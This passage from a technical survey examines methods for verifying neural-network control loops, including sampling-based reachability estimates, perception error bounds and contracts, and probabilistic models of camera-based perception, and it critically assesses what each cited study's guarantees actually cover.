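A wrong estimate of sensitivity does much less harm if we use it only to choose the next simulation. *NeuralExplorer* (Goyal and Duggirala, 2020) trains one network to predict how far the end state moves when the initial state moves by a given vector. A second network predicts the inverse sensitivity, which is how far to move the initial state so that the end state moves by a given vector. After one step of the running example, a run from 0.5 ends at 0.25. To end at 0.4 instead, the end state must rise by 0.15, so the inverse sensitivity is 0.3 and the new initial state is 0.8.

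The training data come from ordinary forward simulations, because any two of them show how a displacement in the initial state changes the final state. To reach a target, NeuralExplorer simulates a run, measures the remaining gap, uses the network to predict a correction to the initial state, and repeats. Goyal and Duggirala summarise the relative prediction error as below 20 per cent, but their tables list errors of up to 70 per cent for the inverse network on a benchmark with a neural controller. The repeated simulations correct many of these mistakes. For a six-variable quadrotor, five rounds reduced the distance to the target to between 2 and 13 per cent of its initial value. The paper gives no guarantee that the search converges.

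Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala (2022), in *NExG*, add such a guarantee. Their algorithm moves only a fraction s of the remaining gap at a time and makes p predictions between simulations. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Over the time considered, the distance between any two trajectories changes by a factor between η₁ and η₂, with η₁ > 0.
- For small displacements, the prediction error is at most e_rel times the length of the true inverse sensitivity, plus a constant e_abs.
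- The number c = 1 − e_rel·η₂/η₁ is positive, e_abs is small enough, and s lies in a suitable range.
- Every state is allowed as an initial state.

Let D be the initial distance to the target. After k simulations, the distance is then at most

(1 − s·p·c)ᵏ·D + e_abs·η₂/(c·s).

The first term shrinks to zero, so the end states converge to a neighbourhood of the target whose radius depends on the constant error, but the theorem does not cover safety.

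The third assumption can be hard to meet. After five steps of the running example, positive states are 32 times closer together while negative ones are as far apart as before, so η₂/η₁ is 32 and e_rel must be below about 3 per cent. The average relative errors of the trained networks were between 4 and 17 per cent. The fourth assumption excludes the usual verification problem, in which the initial set is small. When an initial state leaves such a set, NExG moves it to the nearest state in the set, but the theorem does not cover this step. The software also learns only the direction of the inverse sensitivity and sets the step length by a rule of thumb, so it does not quite match the algorithm in the theorem.

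On 20 benchmarks with neural controllers, NExG ended at 0.3 to 3.9 per cent of the initial distance after an average of 4 to 17 simulations, while NeuralExplorer ended at 4 to 23 per cent after 10 to 30. Goyal and colleagues also compared NExG with the falsifier S-TaLiRo. On one four-variable system, S-TaLiRo's average robustness was still positive after an average of 88 simulations, whereas NExG's was negative after 5, which indicates a violation. These counts exclude the roughly 440 simulations used for training. S-TaLiRo would therefore need fewer simulations overall for a single specification, and NExG saves simulations only if the engineer reuses the network for many targets.

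### Padding the end states

To estimate the reachable set itself, we can simulate trajectories from many initial states and draw a shape around the end states. In *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021) take the convex hull of the end states and enlarge it by a margin ε in every direction. The margin is meant to cover the reachable states that the samples missed.

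For this to work, we need to know a Lipschitz constant L of the map from initial to final states. If every initial state lies within ε/L of a sample, every final state lies within ε of a simulated one, so the padded hull contains the whole reachable set. We also need enough sampling probability everywhere that matters. Lew and colleagues require this only near the boundary of the initial set. Suppose that D balls of radius ε/(2L) cover the boundary, and that a random sample lands in any such ball around a boundary point with probability at least Λ. According to their theorem, the padded hull of M samples contains the reachable set with probability at least

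1 − D·(1 − Λ)ᴹ.

Sampling only the boundary of the initial set requires far fewer samples, but the theorem's stated assumptions do not justify it. The earlier loop with the controller −2·ReLU(x − 0.5), which maps both ends of [0, 1] to 0, is a counterexample with L = 1. If we sample only the endpoints, Λ is 1/2 and the formula gives a probability close to 1 after 20 samples. With a margin of 0.1, however, the padded hull is [−0.1, 0.1], while the true reachable set is [0, 0.5]. The theorem also requires that the boundary of the reachable set come from the boundary of the initial set. This holds for continuous-time systems with Lipschitz dynamics, because their trajectories cannot merge, but trajectories can merge when a controller holds its command between sampling times, as in this example. Covering the whole initial set instead of its boundary also makes the argument valid, but requires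 more samples.

Lew and colleagues test the method on a two-dimensional linear plant with a small ReLU controller. They calculate that 1,400 samples on the boundary are enough for a margin of 0.02 and a confidence of 99.99 per cent, assuming L = 1. The formula gives almost the same number (1,375) for a boundary of length 2. If L were 2, the same 1,400 samples would only guarantee a failure probability below about 18 per cent. Estimating L from simulations would have the same problem as DryVR's learned functions.

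The padded hulls were tighter than the sets from Reach-LP, the sound method of Everett and colleagues, even when Reach-LP split the initial set into 16 cells. The difference grew with the horizon, because sampling does not accumulate enclosure errors from step to step. However, a Lipschitz constant proved for many steps can accumulate these errors, as the constant of 1.5 per step did in the running example.

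### Small probability, large distance

Other methods need no Lipschitz constant because they give weaker guarantees. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Christoffel Functions* (2021) fits a polynomial that is small where simulated end states are common and grows quickly away from them. The estimated reachable set contains every state where the polynomial does not exceed a threshold, such as its largest value on the samples. With enough samples, the probability that a new end state falls outside this set is, with high confidence, at most a chosen value. The paper acknowledges that data-driven methods generally cannot match the soundness of traditional reachability analysis. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) uses the same kind of set but derives its probabilistic guarantee differently.

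A set that misses little probability may still miss states far outside it. For example, a controller might keep a car in its lane from 99.9 per cent of initial states but send it three metres to the left, into oncoming traffic, from the other 0.1 per cent. An estimate that leaves out the oncoming lane misses 0.1 per cent of the probability but is wrong by three metres.

*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) studies how many samples are needed to estimate the geometry of a reachable set accurately. It measures error by the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any point in either the estimate or the reachable set to the other set. A small error means that the estimate comes close to every point of the reachable set and does not extend far beyond it.

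Connecting probability with distance requires three conditions. The initial set must have no thin spikes, the sampling density must not fall below a fixed fraction of the uniform density, and the dynamics must have a Lipschitz constant L. After time T, nearby trajectories are then at most e^(LT) times as far apart as they were at the start. The initial states whose trajectories end within r of a given reachable state may therefore fill a region as small as e^(−LT)·r across. In n dimensions, that region's share of the initial set is roughly (e^(−LT)·r/R)ⁿ, where R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the initial set. Hitting every such region takes on the order of (e^(LT)·R/r)ⁿ samples, times a logarithmic factor. For a fixed R, this is the (e^(LT)/r)ⁿ scaling in the paper's main result.

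The density condition matters in practice. In one test, Liu and colleagues drew a million initial states from a disk and compared three densities. With a uniform density, the Christoffel estimate had an error of 0.007. With the other two, which fell to zero at the edge of the disk, the errors were 0.06 and 0.18, although the reachable set was the same.

### A lower limit on the number of samples

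Liu and colleagues also prove that no clever way of processing the end states can avoid this growth in the worst case. Suppose the samples are independent and

N < (e^(LT)·R/r)ⁿ · ln(1/(2δ)) / 2ⁿ⁺¹.

Then for any estimator there is a system on which its error exceeds r with probability greater than δ. Take LT = 1, R/r = 10 and δ = 0.05, so the required accuracy is a tenth of the initial set's radius. In four dimensions, the limit is

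e⁴ × 10⁴ × 2.303 / 32 ≈ 39,000 samples.

In eight dimensions, the lower bound is about 1.3 billion samples. Meeting the lower bound is necessary but may be far from sufficient. The corresponding upper bound, which guarantees only that the estimate misses no region by more than r, is about 3.4 billion samples in four dimensions, even with uniform sampling. The two bounds grow at the same rate as r shrinks, but the constant factor separating them grows exponentially with n.

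The proof compares two initial sets, each a large ball with a small hole, where the hole is in a different place in each set. The dynamics magnify the holes, so the two reachable sets are more than 2r apart in Hausdorff distance. An estimator needs a sample from one of the two hole regions to tell the sets apart. In four dimensions, with the numbers above, each region accounts for about one initial state in 34,000.

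This construction limits how damaging the result is for safety verification. Verification normally starts from a known initial set, whereas the theorem's estimators use only end states. An estimate that fills both holes is too large, but it contains every reachable state, so it can't produce a false "safe". A similar argument could probably be made for small regions of unusual dynamics inside a known initial set. That would be more worrying, but the theorem doesn't prove it. The result is also a worst case, and far fewer samples can be enough if trajectories converge, as in the running example.

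Choosing samples adaptively might help, and the lower bound does not cover it because adaptive samples depend on each other. Liu and colleagues therefore tested an adaptive method, adversarial sampling, on simulated robot arms with two, three and four joints, under a conventional tracking controller. The method moves the initial states in the direction that pushes their end states away from the centre of the end states found so far. With 3,000 samples, it reduced the error by 39, 36 and 31 per cent compared with uniform sampling. With only one or three samples, it sometimes did slightly worse.

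The table shows how many times as many samples are needed to halve the error, based on the measured rates. The second column gives the corresponding factor from the worst-case bound, 2ⁿ, ignoring logarithms.

| State variables | Worst-case bound | Uniform sampling | Adversarial sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| 6 | 64 | 27 | 13 |
| 8 | 256 | 65 | 23 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that adversarial sampling improves the constants but not the scaling. Their measurements are somewhat more favourable than that conclusion, since the error also falls at a faster rate. But the rate still gets worse with every added joint, and three arms are too few to tell whether a better adaptive sampler could avoid this.

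## Replacing perception with a measured error bound

The sampling methods above treat the whole control loop as a black box, but often only the perception system is one. Engineers can model how a car moves and read the controller's code, but they have no usable model of the camera or of how its images affect the network that interprets them. It makes sense, then, to measure how wrong the perception system can be and use reachability analysis for the rest of the loop.

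### Why a camera defeats direct analysis

To pass a set of states through a camera-based controller, a reachability tool needs the set of all images the camera might take from those states. Nobody has an exact map from states to images, because the surroundings also affect every image. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* states that no established method exists for modelling the range of images a system may encounter in the real world. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) states that "it does not make sense to prove anything mathematically" about the sensor.

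Putting a box around the images does not help much. The lane-keeping system that Hsieh and colleagues study uses colour images of 512 by 256 pixels, so each image consists of 393,216 numbers, and almost all of them can change if the car turns slightly. A box with one interval per pixel value that contains the views before and after the turn also contains countless images that show no road, and the network's output for those could be anything.

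### A set of possible estimates

Instead of modelling the images, we can model only what the perception system outputs, such as an estimate of the car's distance from the lane centre. Let p(x, e) be this estimate when the true state is x and the environment is e, which includes the lighting and the weather. A perception abstraction M assigns to each state x a set M(x) of possible estimates. In the abstract loop, the controller may receive any of them:

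x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(z_t)) for some z_t in M(x_t).

Suppose that M(x) contains the real perception output p(x, e) for every state x and every environment e. Then a proof that the abstract loop never enters the unsafe set also holds for the real loop, because every run of the real loop is also a run of the abstract one. This follows by induction. Every initial state of the real loop is also an initial state of the abstract loop. If the abstract loop can reach x_t, it can also reach the real next state, because p(x_t, e) is one of the estimates it allows at x_t.

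The condition is easy to satisfy if we let M(x) contain every conceivable estimate, but then the car in the abstract loop can steer anywhere and we can prove nothing. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the condition needs to hold only on a set containing all the reachable states. A crude enclosure is enough, so we don't need to know the reachable states exactly beforehand. We can also check the condition on the states that the abstract loop reaches, because the induction above uses it only there.

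In the running example, suppose the controller reads x + v instead of x, where v is a perception error with |v| ≤ 0.1. Then M(x) = [x − 0.1, x + 0.1], and the next state is

x⁺ = x − 0.5·ReLU(x + v).

For x in [0, 1], the largest value is 0.55, at x = 1 and v = −0.1, and the smallest is −0.05, at x = 0 and v = 0.1. The next set is therefore [−0.05, 0.55], compared with [0, 0.5] without perception errors. After ten steps the set is about [−0.1, 0.101] instead of [0, 0.001]. It hardly shrinks after that, because perception errors can mask the remaining deviation, so the controller does not correct it.

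These sets are sound if 0.1 really is a bound on the error. For a real camera that bound has to come from data, and the methods below differ in how they choose M and in what they conclude from the tests. (A Markov model would also give the estimates probabilities, but standard reachability tools can work directly with a set.)

### Starting from what the controller tolerates

Hsieh and colleagues work backwards from the safety requirement. They assume that the loop would be safe with perfect perception and look for the largest errors that keep it safe:

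1. Divide the states into cells, and in each cell collect images together with the true values that the perception system should estimate.
2. Fit a linear function that predicts the system's estimate from the true value. This captures any systematic bias, and its prediction becomes the centre of M(x).
3. With an optimiser, find the smallest distance from this centre to an estimate that would make the controller violate the requirement at the next step. The radius of M(x) is just below this distance.
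4. Insert M into the C code of the controller and the vehicle model, and confirm the proof with CBMC, a tool that verifies C programs.
5. Run the perception system on fresh test images and count how often its estimate lies in M(x). Hsieh and colleagues call this share the precision.

The abstract loop meets the requirement by construction. The data affect only where the sets are centred and how well they match the real perception system.

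Suppose that in the running example the distance of x from zero must never increase. Underestimating a positive x is harmless, because the controller then corrects too little. An overestimate is harmless up to v = 3x, beyond which x⁺ is further below zero than x was above it. The controller therefore tolerates an error of 1.5 at x = 0.5, but no overestimate at x = 0. The radius must be safe for every state in a cell, so it is 1.5 for the cell [0.5, 0.6] and zero for [0, 0.1]. If the real errors reach 0.1, M contains every estimate in the first cell and almost none in the second. Halving the second cell helps, because the radius for [0.05, 0.1] is 0.15 and only [0, 0.05] still fails.

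The same pattern appeared in both case studies, which used simulator-generated images. In one, a network called LaneNet finds the lane markings for an electric car. The analysis covers offsets of up to 1.2 metres from the lane centre and headings of up to 15 degrees, with three types of road and two lighting conditions. The requirement is that a tracking error, which combines offset and heading, never increases. With the finest grid, of 8 by 20 cells, precision exceeded 90 per cent in several cells but was very low in a band of cells where the tracking error is close to zero, including the safest state, with the car centred and pointing straight ahead. Testing on two-lane roads alone gave higher precision because the estimates varied less.

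The other system steers a small farm robot between rows of crops, where a deviation of more than 0.228 metres means hitting the plants. It uses a different network and was tested on three growth stages of corn and two of tobacco, but the pattern was almost identical. To check their explanation, Hsieh and colleagues changed the definition of the tracking error for the car, and the band of low precision moved to the states where the new error is close to zero. The low precision there therefore reflects the strict requirement more than the network.

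Hsieh and colleagues warn that a precision of 90 per cent does not mean the vehicle is safe with probability 90 per cent. The test images are uniformly distributed over each cell, while a real vehicle visits some states far more often than others. Precision also refers to single images, so if one estimate in ten fell outside M(x), independently of the others, only 0.5 per cent of 50-step runs would stay inside throughout. But an estimate outside M(x) may be harmless, because the worst state and the worst direction of error determine the radius for the whole cell.

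The journal version, *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* by Hsieh, Li and colleagues, is more cautious in one respect. It calls M an "approximate abstraction" and describes M containing the perception output as a "strong assumption". But it also concludes that the whole system is safe in the parts of the state space where precision is over 90 per cent, because M is "likely to be an exact abstraction" there. This does not follow, since up to a tenth of the estimates in those parts may lie outside M.

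### Fitting the set to the data first

Li and colleagues reverse the order: they fit M to the data and then check whether the loop is safe with M. They call M a perception contract if it contains the perception output and the abstract loop meets the requirement. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* uses the same term for contracts synthesised from a finite set of images, and evaluates them on a lane-tracking car and a crop-following robot.

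In the method of Li and colleagues, one regression predicts the centre of M(x), and a second finds a radius that covers a chosen share of the errors. A reachability tool then computes the abstract loop's reachable set. If part of this set violates the requirement, the algorithm splits the initial set, removes environments in which the estimates are far from the true values, and fits M again. The result is a contract and the range of environments in which it applies.

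The test case was a simulated aircraft that lands by camera, starting 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point. The environment is described by the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun. After 12 rounds of refinement, the computed reachable set met the requirement. The excluded environments include dim light and also a region of normal brightness where glare from the sun hides the runway. Eight of ten random runs under excluded conditions violated the requirement.

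The final contract contained 92.4 per cent of about 40,000 sampled estimates. To turn this into a statement about new samples, Li and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent samples give a share p̂, then with confidence 1 − δ the true share is at least

p̂ − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For n = 40,000 and δ = 0.001, the subtracted term is 0.009, so the true share is at least 91.5 per cent. (Strictly, this requires a contract fixed before anyone draws the samples.)

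In 30 simulated landings in the permitted environments, the contract contained 98.6 per cent of the estimates, and about 14 per landing fell outside it. All 30 landings still met the requirement, and only one left the computed reachable set, so most misses were evidently small or soon corrected. In a second case study, on a racing drone with twelve state variables, the contract covered only 72.4 per cent of the samples, but all 20 test runs stayed inside the computed set.

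These runs are encouraging, but the proof does not explain them, because it assumes that M contains every estimate and the measured share is below 100 per cent. From the 30 safe landings alone, the formula for a search that finds nothing gives an upper limit of about 10 per cent on the share of unsafe landings, with 95 per cent confidence. To make a probabilistic statement about whole runs, we also need to count runs rather than single estimates in the calibration data.

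### A separate bound for each region

Geng and colleagues do this with conformal prediction. Scoring each run by its largest perception error would give a valid bound but a wasteful one, because the errors depend strongly on where the system is. A camera image may blur at high speed, for example, and a laser scanner may misread a corner. They therefore compute a separate bound for each region of the state space:

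1. Divide the state space into M regions, and give region i a share αᵢ of the total error rate α, so that the shares add up to α.
2. For every calibration run that enters region i, record the largest perception error during its time there.
3. Compute the conformal bound ηᵢ from these scores at error rate αᵢ.
4. Run a reachability analysis that allows any error of up to ηᵢ whenever the state is in region i.

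A new run exceeds the bound in region i with probability at most αᵢ. Summed over the regions, the probability that it exceeds any bound is at most α. The reachability analysis covers every run that exceeds none, so the whole run stays inside the computed sets with probability at least 1 − α, provided that new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs.

In the running example, suppose the errors reach 0.1 when x is above 0.5 but only 0.02 elsewhere. With the single bound of 0.1, the reachable set after five steps is about [−0.097, 0.128]. With a separate bound for each region, it is [−0.019, 0.058], about a third as wide, because the state soon leaves the region with large errors.

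More regions let the bounds follow the errors more closely, but each region then gets a smaller share of α. If ten regions share α = 0.05 equally, each has an error rate of 0.005, and its bound is finite only if at least 199 runs enter the region, compared with 19 for a single region. Even with enough data, the bounds become more extreme. With 1,500 runs and a single region, the bound is the 75th largest score. With seven equal shares, it is the tenth largest score in each region, assuming that every run visits all of them. (Counting a run that never enters a region as a score of zero would also be valid, and would let every region use all the runs.)

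Geng and colleagues choose the regions with a genetic algorithm. It keeps the best half of the candidate partitions and replaces the rest by recombining and mutating that half. It favours small bounds in regions that the system visits often, and gives extra weight to early time steps because errors there have more time to grow. It can also adjust the shares αᵢ. They then compute the final bounds from a separate set of runs, so that choosing the regions does not invalidate the bounds.

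### What the regions gained in two experiments

One experiment uses Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from a 400 by 600 pixel image. The researchers added blur to these images that was absent in training. They simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps, using 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to compute the bounds and 2,000 for testing. Verisig, a reachability tool for neural network controllers, then computed the sets for α = 0.05.

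For comparison, they used an earlier conformal method that gives each time step its own bound. It weights the errors at different times so that all the bounds hold jointly without dividing α among the time steps. In the table, size is the sum of the widths of the reachable sets over all steps, and coverage is the share of test runs whose errors stayed within the bounds. Each region gets an equal share of α.

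| Error bounds | Size of reachable sets | Time (hours) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.845 | 116 | 95.1% |
| 3 regions | 6.072 | 100 | 95.3% |
| 4 regions | 5.266 | 107 | 95.4% |
| 5 regions | 5.141 | 131 | 94.7% |
| 7 regions | 4.360 | 256 | 95.2% |
| Time-based (best of four versions) | 5.508 | 48 | 94.2% |

With seven regions, the sets were 21 per cent smaller than with the best time-based bounds, but the analysis took five times as long. With two or three regions, the sets were larger than with the best time-based bounds. Optimising the shares instead of keeping them equal changed the size by less than 4 per cent.

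Geng and colleagues write that they split the initial positions in this experiment, which span 0.1, into 200 intervals of width 0.0001. These would cover only a fifth of the initial set. A width of 0.0005 would cover all of it, so 0.0001 is probably a misprint.

The extra time comes from branching. If a reachable set crosses the boundary between two regions, Verisig must follow each part separately with its own error bound. In the second experiment, a model racing car takes a corner using a laser scanner, and its controller creates additional branches. The controller always steers fully left or fully right, depending on the sign of the estimated error. Whenever the computed range of estimates includes zero, both commands are possible, so the number of branches can double at every step.

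Geng and colleagues limit this growth by merging similar branches. When there are more than B branches, they group them into B clusters according to the midpoints of their reachable sets. The reachable sets are Taylor models, so for each cluster they average the polynomials and widen the error interval until the result contains every branch in the cluster. Merging is sound because it keeps every state in the original branches, but it can add states that were in none of them.

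| Most branches allowed (B) | Area of reachable sets (m²) | Proved distance from the wall (cm) | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.885 | 9.0 | 49 |
| 50 | 3.063 | 19.9 | 74 |
| 100 | 2.614 | 21.0 | 109 |
| 300 | 2.456 | 21.0 | 213 |
| 500 | 2.446 | 21.0 | 336 |

The proved distance stops improving beyond 100 branches. The car comes closest to the wall just after the corner, before most of the merging happens.

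The gain from regions was much smaller for the racing car. Only one of the twelve region-based versions, which used nine regions, had a smaller area than the best time-based bounds (2.456 square metres compared with 2.469). Its proved distance from the wall was about 21 centimetres instead of 20. Its coverage was 97.5 per cent, well above the required 95, probably because adding up the risks of the regions overstates the total. A method that avoided this addition could use tighter bounds.

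### Verifying a learned image generator

An error bound does not capture how the network turns images into estimates. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) keeps the network in the analysis and replaces only the camera, with a second network trained to produce the images. The controller keeps a taxiing aircraft near the centre of a runway, using greyscale images reduced to 8 by 16 pixels.

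The generator takes four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two latent variables. The latent variables have no fixed meaning but account for differences between images taken at the same position and heading, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. Feeding its output into the controller gives a single network that has four inputs instead of 128 pixels and that existing verification tools can handle.

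They divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells and used branch and bound to find the range of steering commands in each. Then they computed which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts anywhere on it with a reasonably small heading error. If its initial heading is within 10 degrees of the runway's direction, it reaches a small region around the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

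The proof covers every image the generator can produce, but not necessarily every image the camera might take. To measure the difference, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one. In the worst match for the generator they used, the runway's edge line was at a slightly different angle. The generator therefore imitates its training data well, but this does not prove that the remaining differences have no harmful effect on the controller's output. It also provides little evidence about conditions missing from the data, which all came from one 200-metre stretch of runway.

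The proof also leaves out some images that the generator can produce. After the first verification results, Katz and colleagues noticed that latent values near the edge of their range often gave images with artefacts, which may well be unrealistic. They therefore reduced the range from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8], which keeps 64 per cent of the latent space.

Allowing a small change to every pixel of each generated image would strengthen the result. If every real image differed from some generated image by no more than that change, the proof would also apply to real images. Katz and colleagues leave combining generated images with pixel noise to future work. The size of the change needed would still have to come from data.

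*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* uses the same generator for its continuously acting controller, and so inherits the same gap.

### Bounding every pixel

If the scene is simple enough to describe exactly, we can bound the images without a learned generator. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) does this for three standard control problems: a pole on a cart, a pendulum, and a two-link robot arm. The method splits the image into objects whose motion follows from the state. For instance, the angle of the arm's first link determines how far that link rotates in the image.

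For each object, an existing tool called DeepG bounds the brightness of every pixel between two linear functions of the object's rotation or translation. It proposes these functions from sampled transformations, then refines them until they provably hold over the whole range, much as LinSyn does for activation functions. A version of CROWN combines the objects into one picture and propagates the bounds through the controller. The plant model then gives an enclosure of the next states.

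Linear bounds preserve some of the dependence of the image on the state. Suppose a pixel's brightness is (θ − 40)/10 for angles θ between 40 and 50 degrees, and the current enclosure allows 42 to 45 degrees. Linear bounds can reproduce this formula exactly. Interval bounds give only a range for each pixel, here 0.2 to 0.5, so they also allow combinations of pixel values that no single angle produces.

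The method handles colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. At that size, bounding one observation took about 4 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for the cart and 26 for the arm. The sets remained useful for several steps but loosened with time, especially for the arm's second link. They also tended to be looser for larger images, but differences between the controllers may have contributed, because each image size needed its own.

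Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues use interval bounds for more complex scenes in *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*. They model the surroundings as coloured triangles and compute, for a whole region of camera positions, an interval of possible colours for every pixel. If the resulting enclosure hits an obstacle, the algorithm traces the collision back to part of the initial region and splits that part into smaller pieces. This lets the method handle scenes with tens of thousands of edges, even though the interval bounds ignore how pixels depend on each other.

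Both analyses are sound for the rendered scene. They do not prove that a real camera sees the same thing, because reflections, shadows or motion blur missing from the rendering could change any pixel. Estornell and colleagues say that real-world use would need further guarantees about the step from simulation to reality. Habeeb and colleagues cite studies in which most runs that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on a real track, and most safe runs were also safe. This supports testing in simulation, but agreement in most cases is not enough to extend a proof about every rendered run to every real one.

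## Probabilistic models of perception and their validation

An analysis based on error bounds has to allow every error within the bound at every step. This is of little use for a detector that sometimes misses an obstacle altogether, because the analysis must allow it to output "no obstacle" in every frame. In that worst case the car never brakes, so the proof fails. A long run of misses may be very unlikely, but the analysis does not account for how likely each output is. The alternative is to estimate the probabilities of the detector's outputs from test data and use them to compute the probability that the whole system fails.

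### Markov chains with uncertain probabilities

A Markov chain consists of states and the probabilities of moving between them in one step, which depend only on the current state. Suppose a car collides if its detector misses an obstacle in two consecutive frames out of three, and the detector misses it in each frame with probability p. The chain has three states: "no miss", "one miss" and "collision". A miss moves the chain to the next state, and a detection before the collision returns it to "no miss".

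A model checker, a program that analyses such models, can work backwards from the last frame. With one frame left, the collision probability is p from "one miss" and 0 from "no miss". With two frames left, it is p from "one miss" and p² from "no miss". With all three left, it is

p·p + (1 − p)·p² = p²(2 − p).

Test data give only a range for p, such as 0.02 to 0.05. An interval Markov chain replaces each probability with an interval and allows the probability to take any value in that interval at each step. Here the collision probability rises with p, so it lies between 0.08 and 0.49 per cent. In larger models, the checker assigns the most dangerous next states as much probability as the intervals allow.

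An interval Markov decision process also includes choices without probabilities. For example, if the model divides distances into cells, a car may move from one cell to either of two others, depending on where in the first cell it started. The checker uses the more dangerous move. The resulting bound covers every such choice and every probability within the intervals.

### From a confusion matrix to a failure probability

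*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading from camera images. The system fails if the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees. The researchers divide the permitted distances into five classes and the headings into three.

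They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it assigned each true class to each estimated class. The table of these counts is a confusion matrix. Dividing each row by its total gives the probabilities for the model, shown here for the heading:

| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
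| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

At each step, the model draws a distance estimate and a heading estimate independently from these probabilities. A simple controller determines whether the aircraft turns, and hand-written rules move the aircraft to its next class. The model contains neither the camera nor the network, so its size does not depend on the number of neurons. The model checker PRISM takes less than 0.1 seconds to answer a query over the longest horizon in the table below.

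Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a run-time check. On a separate set of images, they looked for patterns of neuron activity that accompanied errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If a new image produces one of the selected patterns, the system discards it and takes another, and it aborts after ten failed checks in a row. The check passes 82.1 per cent of images, and on these the network classifies distance correctly 65.8 per cent of the time and heading 76 per cent, compared with 62.4 and 70 per cent without the check.

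The paper shows the failure probabilities only as graphs, but multiplying out the printed model gives approximate values for an aircraft that starts on the centre line and points straight ahead:

| Failure | 3 steps, no check | 3 steps, with check | 29 steps, no check | 29 steps, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 0.9% | 0.4% | 21% | 14% |
| Turns too far | 1.7% | 0.8% | 25% | 13% |

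A modest gain in accuracy therefore prevents many failures, although the modelled aircraft is still far from safe. Under the model, the probability of ten failed checks in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. This estimate is credible only if successive images fail independently. If the sun is shining into the camera, ten images taken in quick succession will probably all fail.

To account for the limited data, Păsăreanu and colleagues used FACT, a tool that converts the counts into a confidence interval for the final failure probability. It derives a formula for this probability in terms of the unknown transition probabilities, then finds the formula's smallest and largest values within those probabilities' confidence intervals. FACT could not handle more than three control steps within two hours, and even three steps required leaving out every transition that never occurred in the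 data, such as mistaking a left heading for a right one. Leaving these transitions out hardly changed the interval in the one case where a comparison was possible.

The printed FACT input for the system without the check also swaps two counts for images with the aircraft on the centre line. TaxiNet placed the aircraft to the right in 604 of these images and to the left in 40. The swap raises the three-step failure probabilities to about 1.4 and 2.5 per cent. If FACT ran on this input, its intervals exaggerate the benefit of the check.

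### An interval for each cell

Putting a confidence interval on each transition probability and running the model checker on those intervals takes much less computation. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) do this for an obstacle detector in a braking car in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*. They divide the distance to the obstacle into m cells and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection probability in each, a standard interval that is valid for any number of independent yes-or-no trials. They allow each interval an error rate of α/m so that all of them hold simultaneously with confidence 1 − α.

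Each cell's confidence interval covers only the average detection probability in that cell, and the detector may do worse at the cell's far end. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore fit a smooth curve of detection probability against distance and widen each interval by the curve's change across the cell. Their proof assumes that the true probability changes no more than the curve does. Smaller cells need less widening, but they contain fewer images, so their confidence intervals are wider to begin with.

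In the driving simulator CARLA, the car crashed in 330 of 500 test runs, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 62 to 70 per cent for the collision probability. The range from the widened model was consistent with this for every cell size tested. Without the widening, the range was valid only for small cells, and a model with single estimated probabilities was wrong for every cell size. These results are encouraging for the whole procedure, but the confidence intervals for each cell are probably too narrow. The 181,000 images came from 500 approaches, so the roughly 4,300 images in a 5-metre cell come from only 500 independent runs.

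### Testing the model in a new environment

All these probabilities come from one set of conditions. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, add a test of whether the model still fits when the conditions change. Their method has three steps:

1. Build an interval model from sampled pairs of true and estimated states, with a known controller and plant.
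2. Use a model checker to find a lower bound, 1 − β, on the probability that a run meets the specification.
3. Collect new data in the deployment environment and compute the probability, 1 − γ, that the new system lies within the intervals.

The guarantee for the original environment is that a run succeeds with probability at least 1 − β, with confidence 1 − α in the training data. For the new environment, the confidence is 1 − γ.

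The third step applies Bayesian inference in each cell, starting with a uniform prior over all possible distributions of the estimates and updating it with the new counts. The cell's score is the share of the posterior that lies within the model's intervals. For the detector with the interval from 0.02 to 0.05, 60 misses in 2,000 new frames would give a score above 99 per cent, while 100 misses would give a score just under 50 per cent.

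In one case study, a simulated agent must reach a waypoint without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. The model has 576 cells with 200 estimates in each. The resulting lower bound on the probability of success is 69 per cent from the far corner and 84 per cent from the closest starting point tested. In each of four tests in the original environment, all 1,000 simulated runs succeeded, so the bound is valid but loose.

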